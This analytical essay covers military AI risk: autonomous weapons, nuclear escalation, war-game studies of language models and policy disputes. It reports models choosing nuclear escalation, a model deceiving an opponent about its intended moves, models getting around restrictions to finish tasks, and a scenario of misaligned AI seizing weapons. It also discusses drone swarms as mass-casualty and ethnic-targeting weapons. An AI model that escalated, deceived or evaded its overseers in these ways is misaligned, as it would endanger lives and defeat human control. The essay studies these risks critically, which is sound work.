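A war would be harder to stop than a stock market crash, because nobody can impose a halt on two armies. Regulators responded to the crash with more automatic halts in trading, and exchanges used them more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Deaths and sunk ships would also be permanent, whereas share prices recovered most of their losses on the afternoon of the crash.

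In other respects the analogy exaggerates the danger. A trading program can act thousands of times a second at almost no cost, but a weapon takes time to reach its target and can usually be used only once. Two drone fleets might exhaust each other before any head of government had heard about the fight. The clash could become a world war only if leaders escalated it, or if automated forces with much greater firepower did. Automation may leave leaders to decide in a hurry and with poor information, but they can still stop the escalation as long as the decision remains theirs.

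A very small example occurred in Iraq the day after the Tornado's loss, when a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar. Nobody died, and the exchange went no further, partly because the pilot and the Patriot crew were on the same side and their commanders could talk to each other.

### The expected cost of a small rise in risk

Even if such a clash would probably not lead to nuclear war, a small increase in the chance could matter a great deal. Aguirre estimates the cost by multiplying three numbers:

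expected extra deaths = deaths in a nuclear war × chance of the war × relative rise in that chance

He assumes that a large nuclear war would kill one billion to seven billion people in its first year, and cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of such a war over the next few decades. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise this chance by a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%.

- Low estimate: 1 billion × 0.5% × 10% = 500,000 deaths
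- High estimate: 7 billion × 20% × 10% = 140 million deaths, which he gives as roughly 150 million

Defenders of autonomous weapons say they would save soldiers' lives. Aguirre replies that they would save tens of thousands at most, far below even his low estimate. If they saved 50,000, a 1% relative rise in the chance of nuclear war would cancel the benefit at the low end of his figures, and a rise of about 0.004% would cancel it at the high end.

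The weak point is the 10%, which is assumed without any measurement. If autonomous weapons instead reduced the chance of nuclear war by a tenth, the same calculation would show that they saved between 500,000 and 140 million lives. Such a reduction could happen, because a government may feel less pressure to retaliate for a lost drone than for a dead crew. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the effect on nuclear war matters more than the effect on soldiers, but it provides no independent evidence that the effect on nuclear war is harmful.

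### AI in and around nuclear command

A false alarm could lead to nuclear war much more directly. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He judged that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction instead. He was right. The system's satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. It is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, but they would have had only minutes to decide, and relations with the United States were very tense.

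More accurate software would reduce false alarms, but the remaining alarms might still be untrustworthy. Suppose a real surprise attack has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, and a warning system gives one false alarm every five years. Then about one alarm in 2,000 is real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, still only about one alarm in 200 would be real, and officers who had not seen a false alarm for decades might be more willing to believe the next one. The Patriot crews' behaviour suggests that such trust is a serious problem.

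Maas and colleagues think AI could raise the risk of nuclear war in six ways, only one of which is direct control over launches. Some of the six depend on machine error, some on human misjudgement, and some on AI that works well.

| Pathway | Example | What has to go wrong or right |
|---|---|---|
| AI in launch decisions | A system orders a launch after a false alarm | Mostly machine error |
| Pressure on human decisions | Leaders fear a fast AI-assisted attack and act too soon | Human error, even if the AI works or does not exist |
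| AI in supporting systems | A fault disrupts the power supply or the intelligence that leaders rely on | Mostly machine error |
| A distorted information environment | AI-made disinformation convinces a government that an attack is coming | Success for the deceiver, error for the government |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Hackers break into nuclear command systems | Success for the attacker, though the victim may misread the attack |
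| Weaker deterrence | AI finds submarines or missiles that were meant to stay hidden | Success, or a belief in it |

The last pathway is the clearest case of danger from weapons that work. It includes the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe identified, in which a state strikes first for fear of losing its hidden weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* makes the same point about small, stealthy or very low-flying autonomous weapons that could threaten nuclear forces in a surprise attack. Reliable software would make this danger worse, but the danger could remain even if the software were unreliable, because a rival might overestimate what it could do.

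Maas and colleagues define intentional escalation as a state knowingly attacking because it expects to gain. They divide unintended escalation into three kinds. It is inadvertent when leaders act on false information, accidental when nobody makes a properly informed decision to launch, and catalytic when a third party provokes a war between two others. A hacker who fakes a missile attack would be trying to cause catalytic escalation.

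All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges mainly cover the first pathway, which already seems the least popular with governments. The closest precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which still had a few human operators. Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.

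Some researchers also doubt that AI can find mobile missile launchers reliably, because there are too few good images of them to train on. That objection may weaken as AI improves, and it counts against the last pathway more than the others.

A malfunction involving nuclear weapons could do far more harm than one involving drones. Maas and colleagues cite work suggesting that smoke from 100 bombs dropped on cities could cut American and Chinese harvests of maize and wheat by 20 to 40% for about five years and put two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists dispute these climate models, but even a much smaller war could kill a million people across several regions.

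### War games between language models

Leaders are more likely to consult a language model than to let it launch weapons, so researchers have tested what models recommend in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an influential 2024 experiment in which five models played the leaders of invented nations. All five escalated at first, and most of them sometimes chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends this kind of simulation to legal and moral risks.

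The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against one another and against themselves. On every turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one player used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

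Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A developer who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was the most restrained of the three models.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Players reached it three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, the simulation had replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one, as it occasionally did to represent accidents. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could raise a nuclear choice by one to three steps when there were only about nine steps to climb. The rate of all-out war therefore depends partly on how the simulation handled accidents. Still, the two cases illustrate how a malfunction can turn a limited strike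 into a catastrophe when the player's choice is already close to the maximum. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had described its choice as "strictly limited" to military targets.

The models themselves may not be the cause of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe a crisis game in which AI players avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out only when that side was also told to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the explicit objective may not fully explain why the results differ from Payne's.

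Another explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published work on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about how models behave, but very little about how people would.

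*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found less dramatic results. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8 to 22% of the time. The models recommended either use or threats in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real strategy, since weaker states have more reason to rely on nuclear threats.

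The answers were also inconsistent. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. A model whose advice on nuclear threats changes when the question is repeated is unreliable, whichever answer is better. But Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also recommended nuclear use most often.

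The studies therefore point to two different problems. Inconsistent advice is an ordinary malfunction. A model that threatens a nuclear strike because somebody told it to win may be doing its task well, and the fault is in an objective that left out what its users cared about most. More capable models might give more consistent advice but also pursue a bad objective more effectively.

These results are good evidence that a model's advice can depend on a deadline, an objective or chance, which a government would want to know before relying on it. They do not establish how often AI advice would cause a real war. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with no human answers for comparison, and Payne's players had no staff, allies or voters to restrain them. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

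### Misaligned systems with access to weapons

For misalignment to cause a military catastrophe, a misaligned AI has to exist, gain control over weapons or over the information and orders that direct them, and keep people from stopping it.

The best-supported part of the argument is that militaries are giving AI more access. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in March and the 2026 war on Iran revealed extensive American military use of language models. Companies are also building, testing or selling AI agents that combine battlefield data and help manage operations. Even an agent that only sorts intelligence can influence the people who fire missiles.

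However, neither access nor the war games are evidence of misalignment. Once Payne's crises became serious, Claude Sonnet 4 usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. It was deceiving an opponent, which the rules allowed, and a model exceeds its authority only if it breaks a limit set by the people it works for.

If a leading model gets around a restriction to finish ordinary computer work, this shows that instructions do not always control it. That should worry anyone who plans to connect a similar model to weapons. It is much weaker evidence of a hidden aim, because the model may only have put completing its assigned task ahead of the restriction. It is weaker still as evidence that the model could take over an arsenal, which would require it to deceive or defeat people who were trying to keep control.

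But finding no such behaviour in tests would not be very reassuring either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. For example, GPT-5.2's good behaviour without deadlines did not carry over to scenarios that had them.

The argument that a misaligned AI might seek power depends on working weapons even more than the other arguments do. Missiles launched on a false alarm need to work only once, but an AI that meant to stay in control would need its drones to keep obeying it for as long as people resisted, as a human usurper would.

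## Whether both arguments can hold, and what each asks of policy

Critics of autonomous weapons make two claims that seem to conflict. They warn that the weapons would make too many mistakes for a responsible army to use, and that they would kill so efficiently that a small group could destroy a city's population. Defenders can reply that critics have to choose, because drones need to pick the right people to be a good tool for murder, and that accuracy should also reduce an army's mistakes.

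Many critics can escape the charge of inconsistency because they argue that the weapons will turn out either unreliable or reliable, and that either outcome would be dangerous. They don't have to believe the weapons will be both. Kallenborn's argument is a harder case, because he thinks the same swarms, in the same period, would be both effective at killing and bad at judging whom to kill.

### Kallenborn's study

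Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, asked why governments treat weapons of mass destruction separately. He compared drone swarms with existing weapons of mass destruction by how much harm they do, whether they raise special moral objections, and whether they kill in an unusual way. He rejected the usual kinds of definition because a list of weapon types gives no reason to include or exclude a new type, and a definition based only on deaths would cover the airliners used in the September 11 attacks.

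Swarms fail the last test because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives, not disease, poison or radiation. They pass the test of harm because a buyer can keep adding drones. Kallenborn's example, a swarm of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles, would meet virtually any threshold for mass casualties.

For Kallenborn, the moral test depended on who chose the targets. If people did, he saw no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range weapon. A fully autonomous swarm would have to judge whether somebody is holding a rifle or a rake, whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer, and whether a soldier is too badly wounded to fight. He thought no technology available soon could do this in general. He therefore concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, but that swarms as a class are not.

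He uses "fully autonomous" to mean that the drones control their own movement as well as their targeting. A fixed gun turret that picks its own targets on the Antarctic sea ice threatens hardly anyone, but it could reach a research station if it also controlled its own movement.

Kallenborn then assessed how well swarms would fill the roles that states and terrorists have given to weapons of mass destruction. He rated them highly effective for causing mass casualties, especially among infantry and crowds of civilians, who have little or no air defence. He also thought they might attract governments planning genocide, because signs of ethnicity are often visible. For assassination, a single drone would usually be better, since the victim would probably see or hear a swarm coming. Swarms might keep an enemy out of an area, but only as long as their batteries lasted.

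He expected drone swarms to be a poor deterrent, because a deterrent must work reliably against a prepared enemy. He cited an inventory of 537 anti-drone systems on the market, and nets or small arms might stop some swarms. But the evidence he found was mixed. In one modelling study, eight drones were enough to overwhelm an American destroyer's defences and probably score four hits, although jamming would reduce that number.

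Swarms could be both good at massacre and bad at deterrence. A mass killer can choose the least protected victims, while a state that wants to deter a rival has to threaten what the rival values, including things the rival defends well. It is harder to reconcile Kallenborn's claims that swarms could not tell soldiers from civilians but might pick out members of an ethnic group.

### How a weapon can be too effective and too unreliable

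Both arguments can hold if they describe different periods, as in Aguirre's remark about incompetent early weapons and competent later ones. Kallenborn's claims can't be reconciled this way, because he makes both about swarms that somebody could build fairly soon.

His argument works better if the two claims concern different abilities. A swarm causes mass casualties by finding, reaching and killing people, and it is indiscriminate because it cannot judge their legal status. Choussat's point that massacre is easier than battle depends on the same distinction. This seems the most useful of the reconciliations because both claims can be true of the same weapon at the same time.

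Equally accurate software can also give different users very different results. Suppose a drone's software correctly selects 95% of the people its user wants to kill, and wrongly selects 5% of everyone else. An army sends such drones into a town of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are enemy fighters. The software selects 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so 72% of the people it selects are civilians. Now suppose a militia uses software of the same accuracy against an ethnic group that makes up half the town. It selects 475 members of the group and 25 other people, so 95% of the people it selects are people the militia meant to kill.

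The army would consider the weapon unusable, but the militia might gladly use it. Kallenborn could therefore be right about both soldiers and ethnicity, even if software recognised the two with equal accuracy.

A weapon can also be reliable on average but suffer rare common-mode failures, and how much these matter depends partly on how often somebody uses it. Suppose one launch in 100 goes badly wrong because of a fault that all the drones share. A group that plans a single massacre has a 99% chance of avoiding the fault, so the weapon is dependable enough for the group. An army that launches 1,000 attacks a year should expect about ten such failures, which could make the same weapon too dangerous for the army.

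### Where a contradiction remains

These explanations don't make every pair of claims consistent. If a critic says that face recognition is too poor for soldiers to send a drone after a wanted commander, the critic cannot also say that assassins could use the same drone to kill any politician they chose. The assassins might accept several wrong victims for each right one, but then the critic can't call the weapon precise.

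Obedience causes a similar problem. A drone army might keep a tyrant in power permanently or rebel against its owner, but it cannot do both. If there is a 70% chance that the machines would obey throughout, there is at most a 30% chance that they would rebel at some point. A critic cannot consistently consider both outcomes probable, and must treat them as mutually exclusive when adding up the two risks.

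The dilemma also has a limit, because it requires the weapons to do more harm than good both when they work and when they fail. An automatic gun that protects a warship from missiles is reliable enough for that job but almost useless for killing a city's people. The dilemma is therefore much more persuasive for small drones that hunt people than for autonomous weapons in general.

### The humanitarian case also needs competent weapons

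Defenders of autonomous weapons rely on competence as well. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots might eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do. Kallenborn sets out six of his reasons:

- Robots are expendable, so they can wait longer before firing.
- Their sensors may be better than human senses.
- Fear and anger do not cloud their judgement.
- They are less prone to see only what they expect to see.
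- They can combine more information, and faster.
- In teams with soldiers, they could report the soldiers' crimes.

Kallenborn answers that freedom from emotion and bias helps only if a robot's judgement is otherwise nearly as good as a person's. He also doubts that robots would hold their fire much more than soldiers do, because an army would still not want to lose valuable equipment. The second objection looks weaker for a $500 drone than for the machines people had in mind in 2020, since expendable drones make restraint easier for an army that wants it. But Russia's attacks on civilians along the Dnipro show that such drones don't make their users cautious.

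The philosopher Vincent Müller, who with Thomas Simpson proposed the tolerance standard for armed robots, has also argued that killer robots would probably be good news overall. His case depends on robots putting civilians at less risk than human soldiers would. If Arkin and Müller are right about what the technology can achieve, a defender can't dismiss slaughterbots by saying that machines will never recognise people reliably. The defender could still say that an army's robots would have expensive sensors that a terrorist's drones lacked. That may well be true, but the defender would then be reconciling the two claims as critics do, by distinguishing between weapons and users.

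A more accurate weapon might also lead governments to attack more often. Aguirre points out that the United States has shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain countries, and he thinks it might become even less reluctant if strikes killed fewer bystanders. If a weapon halved the civilian deaths per strike but a government made three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

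A sceptic commenting on *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* replied that states go to war mainly over their national interests, and that history does not suggest that precise weapons make them much more willing to do so. The sceptic put deaths in conflicts involving states at 87,000 a year. If automation reduced these by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades, far more than the tens of thousands of soldiers' lives that Aguirre allowed for and slightly more than his low estimate of the extra deaths from nuclear war. But the 25% is as much a guess as Aguirre's 10% rise in the chance of nuclear war, and the answer depends heavily on both numbers.

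### Objections that better engineering would not remove

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow has looked for objections that would apply even to accurate weapons. In 2007 he argued that killing in war is acceptable only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. If a machine really makes its own choices, he argued, neither its programmer nor the commander controls them, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He compared such machines to child soldiers, who can act independently but aren't fully responsible.

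Greater accuracy would make wrongful deaths rarer, but it would not settle who was responsible for them. This objection about responsibility applies mainly to the mistakes of an army that meant to obey the law. It is much weaker for a massacre, because someone who orders a swarm to kill everyone in a street is plainly responsible for the deaths.

In 2016 Sparrow accepted that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics usually admitted, but he still thought that letting machines kill people might fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He conceded that the strongest version of this objection requires us to see the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a soldier's tool for killing, whether using it shows disrespect depends largely on convention, as it does with treatment of the dead. Sparrow nevertheless considered the objection strong enough to justify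 a ban.

The objection from respect would apply even to a single, perfectly accurate drone, so it has little bearing on the risk of a catastrophe. Worries about mistakes should fade as the weapons improve, at least if their control function improves along with their power to kill. Worries about misuse grow, because many of the improvements that help an army also help a murderer.

### What would reduce each danger

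Someone who fears mistakes will want better testing, more accurate target recognition and more human oversight. These measures are worthwhile for an army that intends to obey the law, but some also help a user who doesn't. AI advice on biological weapons raises the same problem.

| Remedy | Effect on mistakes | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Reveals faults, if the tests include the right conditions | None, or makes the weapon more dependable for a killer |
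| Better target recognition | Fewer attacks on the wrong people | Makes selective killing easier |
| A person approves each attack | Prevents some mistakes, if the person has time to think | Slows a killer, who may be able to remove the requirement |
| Ban on small weapons that hunt people | Prevents mistakes with those weapons | Makes finished weapons harder to buy or steal |
| Limits on numbers | Limits the damage from a shared fault | Limits the number of victims |
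| Controls on who gets the weapons | Little effect once an army has them | Stops some killers, but not a government that already has them |

Limits on the number of weapons stand out because they help whichever argument is right. But they look politically difficult while Ukraine and Russia each build millions of drones a year. They would also probably have to apply to autonomous weapons rather than drones in general.

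Cheating would be easy, because a software update might turn a human-controlled swarm into an autonomous one. Kallenborn suggests using a swarm's size as evidence of autonomy, since beyond some number people could not realistically control all the drones. Investigators could also examine the software in crashed drones. Both methods seem better suited to investigating an attack than to checking a country's stockpile. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, he adds that states could require operators to identify themselves to the control system and could keep the authorisation to fire on a separate network.

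Kallenborn also proposes a "swarm score", based on the number of armed drones and the size of their munitions, to decide when a swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction. Classifying a swarm this way might discourage attacks by making foreign intervention more likely. In a 2012 poll that he cites, 17% of Americans supported US military involvement in Syria's civil war, but 63% supported it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people. But the United States did not attack the Syrian government over chemical weapons until 2017, so public support doesn't guarantee a quick response.

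His most awkward proposal is that governments try to develop software that checks whether a target is a civilian. He warns that such software could help autonomous weapons spread by weakening the moral opposition to them. If he is right, software meant to prevent mistakes could increase the number of weapons available for misuse, even if it worked well.

Aguirre would start by banning weapons that are easy to abuse and give major powers little military advantage, such as slaughterbots. He would leave most automated missile defences alone and have governments negotiate rules for tracking and controlling the weapons in between. He also wants more spending on defences, including ones against the banned weapons. This approach fits the argument about mass killing fairly well, because it depends on what a weapon could do in the wrong hands, not on how often the weapon makes mistakes.

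### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the American military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

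On weapons, Anthropic relied mainly on the argument from error. It said in its statement that the best AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that it would not knowingly put American soldiers and civilians at risk. It also said that proper oversight was needed. But it acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. It had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

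Its objection to surveillance was nearly the opposite. The danger there was that AI would work, assembling scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anybody's life. DW quotes Amodei as calling mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The two objections don't contradict each other, because compiling records and deciding whom to kill are different tasks, and an error in a record does less immediate harm than shooting the wrong person.

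An objection based on unreliability holds only until the weapons become reliable, however, and the research that Anthropic offered would make that happen sooner. Once a model could run a swarm dependably for an army, it could probably do the same for somebody planning a coup. Amodei had made this second argument himself in his January essay, which warned of an unbeatable drone army. If the company had relied on it in February, better test results would not have been enough to answer the objection. The Pentagon would also have had to show who could command the weapons and who could stop them.

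The Pentagon's actions also looked contradictory but could be consistent, since a government can believe both that a product is valuable and that its supplier is a risk. DW reported that officials had threatened to use a Cold War-era law to force Anthropic to comply, and days later, on March 3, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk. The judges were applying a 2018 procurement law, so their ruling doesn't settle whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets.

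On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request still seemed to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's reason was that, in three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

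A supplier can control access through its contract terms, but the dispute illustrates how weak such a control can be. The terms bind only that company's customers, and a government can look for another supplier. The "any lawful use" term would leave the law as the main limit, and American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

### The UN talks

Governments tried to agree on limits of their own in November 2026, at a review conference in Geneva for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts the proposal's potential supporters, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous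 weapons* (2026) explains that some of the 98 are only open to negotiating an agreement.

The conference decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. On November 21 the delegates settled for more expert talks in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be binding.

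Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker overnight. At about two in the morning, it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording is consistent with this account. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

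The missing words matter more for misuse than for mistakes. If the main danger were mistakes by law-abiding armies, Russia's position would have some force, because the laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and better testing would help them comply. An agreement that only clarified those laws could still be useful, but it would do little about someone who intends to break them. A prohibition wouldn't persuade that person either, though it might lead factories to make fewer finished weapons, leaving fewer for a murderer to buy or steal.

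The International Committee of the Red Cross's position addresses both dangers. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and also those that target people. For all others it wants limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use. The ban on unpredictable weapons would matter less as the technology improved, but the ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

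Even a strong agreement under this convention would not cover riots or other internal disturbances, because the convention applies only to armed conflict. A ruler who used drones to put down peaceful protests might not violate it.

Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting ban. But the United States, Russia and China never did, and five of Russia's neighbours have left it since 2025. Aguirre prefers the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. It is closer to the argument about mass killing, because it bans a whole class of weapons however well they work. All three powers also joined it. But it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. Autonomous weapons would be at least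 as hard to inspect, because the forbidden part may be only software.
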